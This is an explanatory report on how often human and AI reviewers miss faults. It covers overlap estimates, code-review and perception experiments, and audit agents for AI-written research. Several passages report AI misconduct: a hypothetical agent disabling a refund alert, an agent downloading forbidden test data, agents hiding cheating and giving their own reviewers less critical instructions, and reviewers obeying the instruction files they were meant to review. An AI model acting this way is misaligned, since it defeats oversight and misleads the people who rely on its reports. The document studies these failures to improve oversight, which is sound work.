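An AI reviewer can miss the same faults each time it reads a piece of work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had a language model look for faults in short programs that had already passed some tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. If the readings had been independent, eight would have caught about 60%.

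*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the estimate is still useful as a minimum when reviewers tend to notice the same things. In its example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 conference submissions, and human experts accept 120 of them. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated six. By the same reasoning as before, the three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers. However, if the reviewers specialise in different subjects, they will share few finds for that reason alone, and the estimate may be too high.

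The overlap between the reviewers' finds gives no useful maximum for the number of acceptable papers they missed, because all 800 papers that nobody nominated could be acceptable and the finds would look the same. To narrow the range, the experts have to judge a random sample of the 800. Chang and Zhang calculate that 192 papers would be enough to estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. They sample only from the papers that nobody nominated, since any missed paper must be among them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) also recommends this.

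The method works for conference papers because it defines an acceptable paper as one that the experts would accept, so the experts can't be wrong about which papers are acceptable. Billing reviewers can draw a random sample of the changes that nobody has flagged, but they may still overlook faults in the changes they sample.

### Kinds of fault that appear only once

Reviewers may also want to know whether there are kinds of fault they have not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which Chang and Zhang trace to a 1953 paper on counting species, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the billing reviewers read 200 random transcripts, sort the faults they notice into kinds, and find that six kinds appear in only one transcript each. The estimated chance that the next transcript will show a new kind is then 6/200, or 3%.

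To see why, imagine that the reviewers had read the same 200 transcripts in a different order. If a transcript containing one of the six kinds had come last, that kind would have been new to them. For any other transcript, they would already have seen everything in it. Six of the 200 possible last transcripts would therefore have brought a surprise, and the next transcript should be about as likely to bring one. (If a single transcript can show several new kinds, the 3% is the average number of new kinds per transcript.)

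At that rate, another 200 transcripts would reveal at most about six new kinds, and probably fewer, since new kinds become harder to find as the list grows. The reviewers can use this to decide whether more reading is worth the time. The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds remain or how serious they are. A very harmful kind that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts adds almost nothing to the 3%.

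This reasoning holds only if the next transcript comes from the same source as the first 200. If the company switches to a new model or gives its agents access to the live database, new kinds of fault may become much more common. Chang and Zhang set a similar condition for their version, which estimates what an extra reviewer would add. In their conference example, 90 of the accepted papers were supported by only one of the three reviewers, so a fourth reviewer of the same sort would find at most 90/3 = 30 more. That limit does not apply to a reviewer of a different sort.

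The 3% estimate also depends on what the reviewers can recognise. If 50 of the 200 transcripts contained rounding errors and the reviewers noticed none of them, rounding would be missing from their list of kinds and would not affect the estimate.

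## Experiments on people who review changes without being told the risk

A reviewer may approve the rounding change because she has never heard of rounding half a cent to the nearest even cent, or because she knows the rule but does not think of it while reading a pull request about speed. A reminder to check rounding helps only if she already knows the rule. Researchers can give the reminder to some reviewers and not others to measure how often people overlook faults they would recognise if they looked for them.

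### Reviewing code with and without a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines. The change was part of a system that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told the developers only that they were studying ways to improve code review.

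The change contained a deliberately planted security flaw. For 80 developers, it was an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker add commands to a database query by typing them as user input. Textbooks describe this attack, and the flaw is recognisable in code. The other 66 developers received a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so someone could gain by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary programming bug.

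Fifty-two of the 80 developers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, and developers could find either from the lines on the screen alone. The rounding change is more like the unchecked number, since a call to a standard function doesn't resemble any well-known mistake.

The researchers then told the developers that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, and seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it. The remaining 60 developers, 41% of the total, never found the flaw. The warning may not account for all 20 of the later finds, because the experiment had no comparison group that looked again without a warning.

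A later experiment avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 150 developers to four groups and gave them all the same 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers asked everyone to assume the code passed its tests. They told three groups that they were interested in security and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these groups also received a checklist.

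| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same request and a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across the two flaws, reviewers noticed a flaw 12% of the time when security was not mentioned and 54% of the time when it was. Braz and colleagues describe the prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds (finds divided by misses). The recognition rate rose about four and a half times.

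The one unprompted reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of leak, so his employer had in effect already prompted him. The others' most common explanation for missing it was that they were focused on something other than security. The most common explanation for missing the MD5 problem was a lack of knowledge or experience, which a reminder cannot fix.

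Programmers writing code show a similar pattern. Braz and colleagues summarise a study by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 20 computer science students received a programming task with no mention of security, and none of them stored passwords securely. Another 20 received instructions to make their solution secure, and 12 of them achieved at least some security.

The exact rates may not apply to a company's own reviewers. The participants were volunteers, they didn't know the codebase, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment didn't finish it. The prompt also always named the right kind of fault, whereas a manager might ask for a security review when the only fault is a rounding error.

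### Checklists

The two checklists came from a longer one by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The seven-item checklist contained only questions relevant to the change, but neither checklist reliably improved on simply asking reviewers to focus on security.

The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For MD5, the seven-item list raised detection from 61% to 68%, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 28. Both checklist groups did far better than the reviewers who were told nothing about security. A security checklist would therefore probably improve a company's reviews, though a one-sentence request might work as well.

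Participants' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Many had noticed the flaw before they reached the relevant question, and a few read the checklist only after finishing the review. One had considered MD5 but thought it was a good choice because he didn't know how weak it was. Still, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist found it helpful, and some said a question made them go back to a line they had passed over.

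Older trials of software inspection, a more formal kind of review that includes a meeting, had conflicting results, according to a summary by Braz and colleagues. Oladele and Adedayo found that students with a checklist noticed more faults than students reading without guidance and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan also tested students but found no significant difference between the two methods. Two trials in which people inspected written software requirements found no significant difference either.

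Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a role instead of a list of questions. One person might read as a tester and another as a customer, each looking for what someone in that role would need. At the billing company, a reviewer reading as a member of the finance department would have a reason to ask what happens to half-cents, even if nobody had put rounding on a checklist. But she would still have to know what the finance department cares about.

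### Rare faults

Every developer in these experiments was given a faulty change to review. A reviewer at the billing company mostly reads sound changes, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%.

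*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether, when targets are rare, people become worse at telling them from other objects or demand more evidence before reporting one. The analysis found a large increase in the evidence people demanded and no reliable change in their ability to tell the difference. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the effect is less certain because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, a common sign that journals have published striking findings and left out weak ones.

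A code reviewer who has approved 100 sound changes may dismiss a doubt about the next one. Even when developers reviewed only a single change, three of those who reported the SQL injection only after the 2021 warning said they had lacked confidence the first time. A reviewer's attention may also lapse. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

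The laboratory miss rates don't transfer directly to code, because the combined experiments used letters, shapes, objects, baggage and medical images. A person who looks straight at the letter T will normally recognise it, but a reviewer can read a faulty line several times without seeing the problem. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept them aware of how rare targets were. Code reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people start to count borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare. A code reviewer who did this might object to minor issues such as variable names when there are few real faults to find.

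Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list experiments that made people wait before answering, split the image into two halves, or showed people which parts they hadn't looked at yet. None of these removed the low-prevalence effect, but planting extra targets and telling people afterwards where those targets were did help.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, with each target appearing in 10% of the ordinary trials. The 67 students whose planted targets were all the same letter became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a follow-up experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at letters resembling the target planted most often, but planted targets didn't make them examine more of the screen, which may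 explain why the benefit didn't spread.

If this holds for code, planting faults would improve the billing company's reviews as well as measure them, but only for the kinds of fault that were planted. The company found a recognition rate of 30% when 20 of the 160 changes contained a planted fault. Its reviewers might notice a smaller share in an ordinary week, when there are fewer faults to find.

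### Unexpected faults in plain view

People in these search experiments know what the target looks like. When people don't expect an object, they can miss it even in full view because their attention is on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people who count basketball passes in a short film fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

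Drew and colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla in lung scans that radiologists were searching for signs of disease, and nearly 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers other experiments that used unexpected findings that matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. Expertise can even make people more likely to miss something irrelevant. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint more often than novices did. The researchers take this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out what doesn't help them match prints.

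Unlike the gorilla used in attention experiments, a software fault matters to the reviewer's task, so an experiment with written reports is a closer comparison. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong there. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal result from an eye examination, placed in a passage about bones, and only 22% noticed it.

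These rates may be too low. A physician could notice the eye examination but leave it out of her answer, since a normal result isn't an abnormality. But people in a pilot test readily found the inserted text when told to look for it.

An agent's mistakes will usually look more like the eye examination than the television quotation. The rounding change, for one, looks like ordinary tidying.

### When a prompt helps and when it narrows attention

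Asking reviewers to look for something specific can also make them miss other things. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a gorilla waving. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. The other group had only to say what they concluded from the data.

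Among the 33 students in the analysis, the odds of discovering the gorilla were almost five times higher for those who were not given the hypotheses. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant. The students with hypotheses also had more work to do, which may have left them less time or patience to explore.

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that nobody explores data without hypotheses, because expectations always guide what people observe. They also criticise the experiment for deliberately distracting the students. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that the distraction was what they wanted to test, and that the gorilla was only a way to tell whether students had plotted the data. They accept that everyone brings background knowledge, but distinguish this from an idea someone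 sets out to test.

Both sides have a point that applies to code review. An unprompted reviewer still follows her own habits, as the bank employee did. And many of the students with hypotheses missed the gorilla because they never plotted the data, not because they overlooked it in a plot. They could answer their three questions without making one.

The gorilla result fits with the experiments on security prompts because a prompt changes which checks people carry out. The request to focus on security led developers to examine log messages and password protection, which many would otherwise have skimmed. The three hypotheses led students to calculate averages and correlations, and many skipped the plot that would have shown them the oddity. A prompt helps when it leads to a check that exposes the fault and the reviewer knows enough to understand the result, but it does harm when it draws the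 reviewer away from a check that would have found the fault.

Prompting a reviewer to look for one kind of fault can reduce the total she finds if it makes her miss more faults of other kinds. Suppose there are 100 faults, ten of each of ten kinds, and an unprompted reviewer notices 12% of each kind, the rate in the 2022 experiment. She finds 12 faults. When prompted to look for one kind, she finds 54% of those ten faults, or about five, so she has to find about seven of the other 90 to match her earlier total. If the prompt lowers her recognition rate for those 90 from 12% to less than about 7%, she finds fewer faults overall. She might still prefer the prompt if its kind of fault is especially common or harmful.

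Neither security experiment measured this drop. The code in the 2022 experiment had no other known faults for prompted reviewers to overlook. In the 2021 experiment, 76 developers found the ordinary bug in their first review, and nobody reported it in the second review, when developers were looking for a vulnerability. This is only weak evidence of narrowing, because the developers who hadn't found the bug by then had already missed it once.

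Eight developers who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer given a vague warning may look for any problem and stop after finding one. Similarly, finding one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice another.

Reviewers can reduce the conflict by first reading each change without looking for anything specific, then reading it again for a named kind of fault. The 2021 experiment followed this order, and the second pass added 20 finds to the original 66. However, two full passes would halve the number of changes that the billing reviewers can cover in the same time. The same choice between open and specific instructions arises when the reviewer is a language model.

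### Does reviewing require more understanding than writing?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that programmers need to understand a system better when working with AI than without it. Reviewers may think they understand a change when they don't. In one psychological study he cites, people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers. He expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, because people with little skill tend to overestimate it.

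Some of the developers who missed MD5 fit this description. One thought it was a good choice, another expected that a setting elsewhere in the software could replace it, and a third assumed that someone else would assess security separately. These beliefs made further checking seem unnecessary to them.

But a lack of understanding explains only some of the failures. Unprompted reviewers missed 88% of the flaws, while those asked to focus on security missed 46%. They learned nothing from the prompt except the definition of a vulnerability. So in roughly half of the unprompted misses, the reviewers probably knew enough to recognise the flaw but weren't looking for it.

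The experiments also give little support to the prediction about junior programmers. Years of professional experience made no significant difference in either security experiment, though a habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code did help with some of the flaws. Among the physicians, 61% of senior staff and 43% of those still in training noticed the inserted sentence, a difference that could be due to chance.

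None of these experiments compares reviewing with writing, and the researchers wrote the faulty code themselves, so the experiments can't show whether an agent's faults are harder to spot than a person's. They do show that experienced developers often miss serious flaws in short, human-written changes, so part of the difficulty comes from reviewing itself.

General vigilance seems unlikely to achieve much, although Spinellis advises reviewers to be more vigilant. According to Kates and colleagues, earlier research suggests that knowing about inattentional blindness does not by itself protect people from it. After the 2021 warning, developers knew that the code contained a vulnerability, yet 45 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number missed it again.

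### What a diff cannot show

Spinellis also cites research on automation in which people were less likely to notice problems that the automated system had failed to address. In code, such a problem could be a missing test or missing error handling, neither of which would appear in the diff. The developers in the 2021 experiment had an easier task because the lines they reviewed contained everything they needed to find the flaw.

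Suppose the billing company's refund code is in a file that the agent did not touch. When a customer cancels a charge of $10.125, this code rounds half a cent up and calculates a refund of $10.13. A safeguard blocks any refund larger than the invoice. Under the old rule, the invoice was also $10.13, so the refund went through. After the agent's change, the invoice is $10.12, so the system blocks the refund.

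The refund code relied on invoices rounding half a cent up, and it was correct until the agent changed that rounding. The agent should have updated the refund code in the same pull request, but the diff shows only the invoice file, with no sign that a change is missing. Suppose also that refused refunds triggered an alert while the agent was testing, and the agent switched the alert off in the company's monitoring service. The diff wouldn't show this either, because that setting is stored outside the repository. Customers would stop getting some refunds, and the company would not be alerted.

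The reviewer would find the changed rule if she were prompted to check rounding, but she could still miss the refunds if she looked only at the diff. If she were asked "What else uses the invoice total?", she would search the whole codebase and find the refund code and its safeguard. She wouldn't need to suspect rounding beforehand, but she would have to try an amount that ends in half a cent to see the failure.

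To notice that the agent has left something out, she needs some idea of what the diff should contain. Before opening it, she could list what a change to invoicing ought to include, such as matching changes to refunds and a test that old invoices still come out the same. To find out about the alert, she would have to read the agent's transcript or the monitoring service's record of changed settings. She has 15 minutes per change to do all of this.

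## Experiments on AI reviewers, alone and working with a person

A language model doesn't have to stop after 15 minutes, so it can read all 1,200 of the week's changes, along with the transcripts and the monitoring service's records. This would reduce the number of faults missed because nobody opened the right item. The recognition rate then matters most, and in experiments it has ranged from about 1% to over 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what people ask the AI reviewer to do and which records they give it.

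### Checking a report against its records

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that analyses data for scientists over many rounds. A director agent sends requests to other agents, which write code, run it and report back. After each request, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far. It also keeps every version of the code, labelled with the round and request that produced it. An audit agent can therefore start from a number in the final report, find the request that produced it, and open the code as it stood at the time.

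The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars of varying brightness. They altered 25 to make the research look better, for instance by changing a number, exaggerating an effect, deleting a caveat or describing a check that never took place. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of altered claims.

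The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of altered claims the auditor flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1. The audit agent scored 0.965 with the records, or roughly two mistakes per 50 claims, but only 0.268 with the report alone, because it had nothing to compare the claims with. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, but the auditor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as not flagging. If it raised no false alarms, a score of 0.268 means it caught about four of the 25 altered claims.

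Auditors sometimes missed altered claims even when they had records to check. The researchers ran the same test on reports from Kosmos, another automated research system, and from an ordinary coding agent. Both had kept records, but less orderly ones, and the auditors scored lower. One altered claim in the Kosmos report raised the coverage of a colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary they consulted only pointed to another file that contained the true figure. Four of nine auditors missed another altered claim, which lowered an error rate from 43% to 34%. The correct figure was in the printed output of a notebook, not in the main table of results.

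In its original report, the coding agent warned that it had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, which tends to make a model look better than it is. The altered report left the warning out, and all three auditors missed the deletion. Evidence of this reuse was still in the records, but it was scattered across separate experiments. A missing warning is harder to catch than a suspicious number because the auditor has nothing specific to look up. Reviewers have the same difficulty when agents leave things out of descriptions of their code.

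Real reports would be harder to audit than these, partly because half the claims in the test were false. An auditor that misses one in 25 false claims and wrongly flags one in 25 sound ones would have an F1 of 0.96 in this test. If only ten claims in 1,000 were false, the same auditor would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 40 sound claims, so about four out of five of its flags would be wrong.

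Second, the researchers altered only the report, so the records remained accurate. When an agent makes a mistake in the analysis, its report and records can still agree. In a project on the immune system, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes as closely related if their names began with the same letters, such as CD. The groups were biologically meaningless, which undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit found the mistake, but recognising it required knowing that genes with similar names may be unrelated. Queen and colleagues therefore say that their test measures how well auditors find errors in records, not how well they check whether the science is correct.

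### Tracing a result back to a forbidden download

Provenance also helped the researchers find a fault they had not planted. They had asked DiscoveryAgent to predict how mutations affect protein function, and had held back part of the data to test its predictions. An audit agent traced some stored predictions that DiscoveryAgent was using back to the test data, which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded from the internet despite an instruction not to.

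Someone reading only the final report would have seen a good score and no sign that the system had seen the answers. The audit agent also identified the round in which the download happened, so the researchers could return to an earlier checkpoint, block the relevant web addresses and rerun the later rounds without discarding the whole project. They then ran a small look-back search, using audit agents to check the new rounds for further access to the test data.

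Provenance would help the billing company less with the rounding change, because the agent makes no claim about rounding that an auditor could trace. A reviewer could instead ask the AI to list everything in the diff that the description doesn't mention. The list would include the changed function, but someone would still have to recognise that the change matters.

### People with and without an audit agent

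Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to look for errors in a paper that an AI had written about the protein project. The researchers planted 36 errors, after discarding candidates that were too easy or almost impossible to find in that time. Four people, chosen at random, received the paper and the code, and could search for keywords but not use AI tools. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent they could question.

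| Result | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The researchers describe this as finding 14 times more errors, but the four people without an audit agent found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. With four people in each group, one unusually good or careless reviewer could also change the averages considerably. The difference is large enough to suggest that the audit agent helped, but the groups are too small to estimate by how much.

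The audit group had both the AI and the extra records, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Many reviewers already use AI tools, so it would be useful to add a third group with an ordinary coding assistant, the paper and the code. If that group did nearly as well as the audit group, the checkpoints would have added little.

Even with the audit agent, each person found only about a tenth of the planted errors. That group's other 19 findings matched no planted error and could be false alarms or real faults in the AI-written paper.

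Participants also improved some of the audits in these sessions. One doubted an inconsistency that the audit agent had flagged and pointed to evidence in a figure. The agent then distinguished the two quantities it had confused and withdrew its claim. Another participant asked specifically for an audit of the methods, which found that the numerical precision stated in the paper didn't match the code.

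### Reviewing rules that have no right answer on file

AI reviewers did far worse in an experiment on agent instruction files. These are text files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository, such as which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. A bad line in one can affect everything the agents do there. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected concerns that reviewers had raised about changes to such files in popular open-source projects. One reviewer pointed out that a rule letting the agent print any file would also let it read a file of secret credentials and send them to the model.

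Two people checked each concern by looking at whether the author had acted on it, how others had replied and whether it was factually correct. Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers the same changes, with the full repository as it stood at the time, and counted how many of 1,912 validated concerns each raised.

| AI reviewer | Model | Concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 (3.9%) |
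| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |
| All three combined | | 132 (6.9%) |

In 347 of the 446 pull requests, none of the three reviewers recovered any of the concerns. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught.

These results are compatible with the audit agent's near-perfect score because the tasks were different. The audit agent received a list of claims and had to compare each with records that contained the answer. The instruction-file reviewers received a change and a general request to review it. About a third of the human concerns were about something missing from the file, such as a prerequisite that an agent would need to know. Others were about whether a rule was worth having. A reviewer can't settle such questions by comparing a sentence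 with a record, because they depend on what the project's maintainers want.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to this lack of an independent way to establish the right answer. Their breakdown only partly supports that explanation. OpenCode, the best of the three overall, recovered about 2% of the concerns about whether content belonged in the file. It recovered only about 5% of the concerns about correctness, though it could have checked many of them against the repository. None of the three recovered any of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed. In one case, the instruction file referred to an old directory that the repository didn't contain, and OpenCode praised the file for getting the folder structure right.

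So the reviewers also failed to make comparisons that were available to them. To test why, the same AI reviewers could be asked to check every statement in each file against the repository, one at a time. If recall on the factual concerns rose sharply, the general request would be much of the problem. Checking this way would probably do little to reveal the missing prerequisites.

Coding agents normally load a repository's instruction file as instructions to themselves, and Yang and colleagues report that in several cases the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. For instance, a reviewer that reads a rule against criticising the folder structure might then not mention problems with that structure.

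The AI reviews may have been more useful than the low percentages suggest, because the benchmark gave no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised. Each product also ran only once, and some of the reviews were cursory; 141 of Codex's 446 were shorter than 600 characters. AI reviewers do better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which single tools recovered 20–32% of human concerns and four tools together recovered 41.5%, and another in which the best tool scored 73–77%.

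The experiment also lacks a human comparison. A second person reviewing the same file wouldn't raise all of the first one's concerns either. Research on scientific peer review suggests how much two reviewers can differ.

### AI referees of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most from *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and the rest from AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could read each manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

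| Referee | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human referee of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human referee, but more of their correct criticisms were about something significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is large enough to rule out chance.

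These are averages per criticism, and the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of each paper. Human referees had no limit and averaged about nine, including many minor ones. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a disadvantage for the AI, but it may also have raised the AI's averages by forcing it to choose its strongest points. In total, the best human referees made about twice as many correct, significant and well-supported criticisms as GPT-5.2. An author who wants to know about as many serious problems as possible might therefore prefer the human review.

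A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a given human referee had raised, while another human referee raised about 26%. Even experts, then, normally miss most of what another expert notices. The instruction-file reviewers' 1–4% is still far lower, although scientific papers and instruction files are too different to compare directly.

About 26% of the AI criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the other AI criticisms, but less often considered them highly significant. One AI reviewer can therefore add to a human panel, but three would be a poor replacement for the panel because they would raise only 46% of the human referees' criticisms, even though they commented on the same parts of the paper in 83% of cases.

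Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers also made the same point more often than pairs from different people (about 21% of the time, compared with 3%). An estimate of the number of missed faults based on the overlap between two AI reviewers would therefore probably be too low.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over a long paper and its supplementary files, and exaggerating minor problems. The second resembles the audit agents' trouble with scattered records.

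The experiment cannot measure what share of the faults reviewers found, because nobody knew every fault in the 82 papers. When two of the scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on whether it was significant only 60% of the time. The AI models date from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

### Do AI reviewers find only what people ask about?

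In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, describes his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often had one AI agent review another's work. In straightforward cases, the reviews were reasonable if he told the reviewer not to trust the first agent's description. But reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless he told them to look for it and described the kind he meant.

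In one example, he had agents write questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but by mistake the questions already contained the answer to one of the intermediate steps. When he asked an AI to show him some of the data, it presented a tidy sample and implied that all was well. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the problem immediately. In another case, an AI merged several approaches to a task without clearly saying that one of them got its high score by cheating. It said so at once when he asked.

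Asking reviewers about cheating didn't always work. Greenblatt saw reviewers accept work as sound because of the agents' write-ups, occasionally even when he had named the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical. Reviewers' assessments could also be a poor measure of actual progress, partly because runs with cheating accomplished less but looked better.

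Greenblatt is describing his own experience and does not count how often each problem occurred. He says he uses AI for unusually difficult work that is hard to check, where he expects these problems to be more common. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would become much rarer within a year.

*The Bug That Shipped*, a single-author newsletter article from Vagabond Research, attempts to measure how much a pointed question helps AI reviewers. Five AI models wrote code for ten tasks in which a common mistake causes trouble once the software is in use, then reviewed their own code. Over 3,000 trials, they caught the intended problem 13% of the time when given a general request for review and 100% of the time when asked a pointed question.

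One task was to write code that tries again when an outside service fails. The models wrote code that made every client wait the same fixed times between attempts, so after an outage thousands of clients could all return at once and overwhelm the service again. In general reviews, the models caught this 4% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the code simultaneously, they all explained the problem and suggested adding random delays.

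The models did worse when the fault depended on how a company would run the software. In another task, they wrote a program that runs scheduled jobs, such as processing payments. If a company runs two copies of the program, as many do for reliability, both carry out every job and customers pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this in a general review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. No line of the code is wrong, so a reviewer has to think about circumstances outside the code. The billing reviewer faces the same problem with the refund code.

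The pointed questions behind the jump from 13% to 100% nearly gave the answers away. Someone who asks about 1,000 simultaneous clients already suspects a problem with simultaneous clients. The 100% therefore shows that the models could work out the consequences of a situation once someone had described it, but not that a reviewer without that suspicion could get the same result. The general request to focus on security that helped human reviewers was a much smaller hint.

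A proper test would also ask the same questions about sound code, to see how often the models report a problem that isn't there. Greenblatt once asked an AI to look for issues in work that had none, and it kept asking him which issue he was hinting at. Neither his account nor the newsletter has been peer reviewed. The newsletter's author chose the ten tasks, so the 13% may not apply to ordinary code.

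AI reviewers can find faults that nobody asked them about. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, AI referees given only general criteria made many correct criticisms, including some that no human referee had made. However, the evidence suggests that AI reviewers often know enough to recognise a fault that they don't mention in a general review. A specific question can then lead them to report it, as it sometimes does with people.

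For the billing company, this makes a list of questions more useful to an AI reviewer than to a person. Checklists added little in the human experiments, and people have limited time, but a model can answer each question separately for all 1,200 changes. Asking whether a change alters the total of any possible invoice, including totals that end in half a cent, would probably expose the rounding change, but somebody has to think of that question first.

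### Leaving the judgement to people

More questions also produce more false alarms. If the company asks ten questions about each of the 1,200 changes, it gets 12,000 answers. If the AI wrongly reports a problem in 1% of them, the reviewers have 120 false alarms to investigate. At 15 minutes each, that takes 30 of their 40 hours.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific peer review. As AI reviewers raise more objections, the difficulty shifts from finding possible faults to deciding which ones the evidence supports. In a set of reviews designed to miss as little as possible, 96.3% of the concerns had not yet been supported, narrowed or rejected. The paper proposes treating a review as a list of concerns, then revising it by checking each concern and recording the outcome.

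A company could have AI spot possible problems and leave people to judge them. Park, Barreto and colleagues built such a system for testing shopping chatbots (*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). One AI agent suggests ways to provoke a harmful answer, another flags possible failures, and a third drafts a report. The human auditor decides what counts as a failure and what to submit.

With the AI's help, 71 auditors raised the average success rate of their attacks on the chatbot from 4.0% to 14.2% and tried a wider range of attacks. However, they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, so the AI in effect made many of the judgements that were formally theirs to make. The task differs from reviewing agents' work because the auditors were trying to make a chatbot fail and could see its answer straight away.

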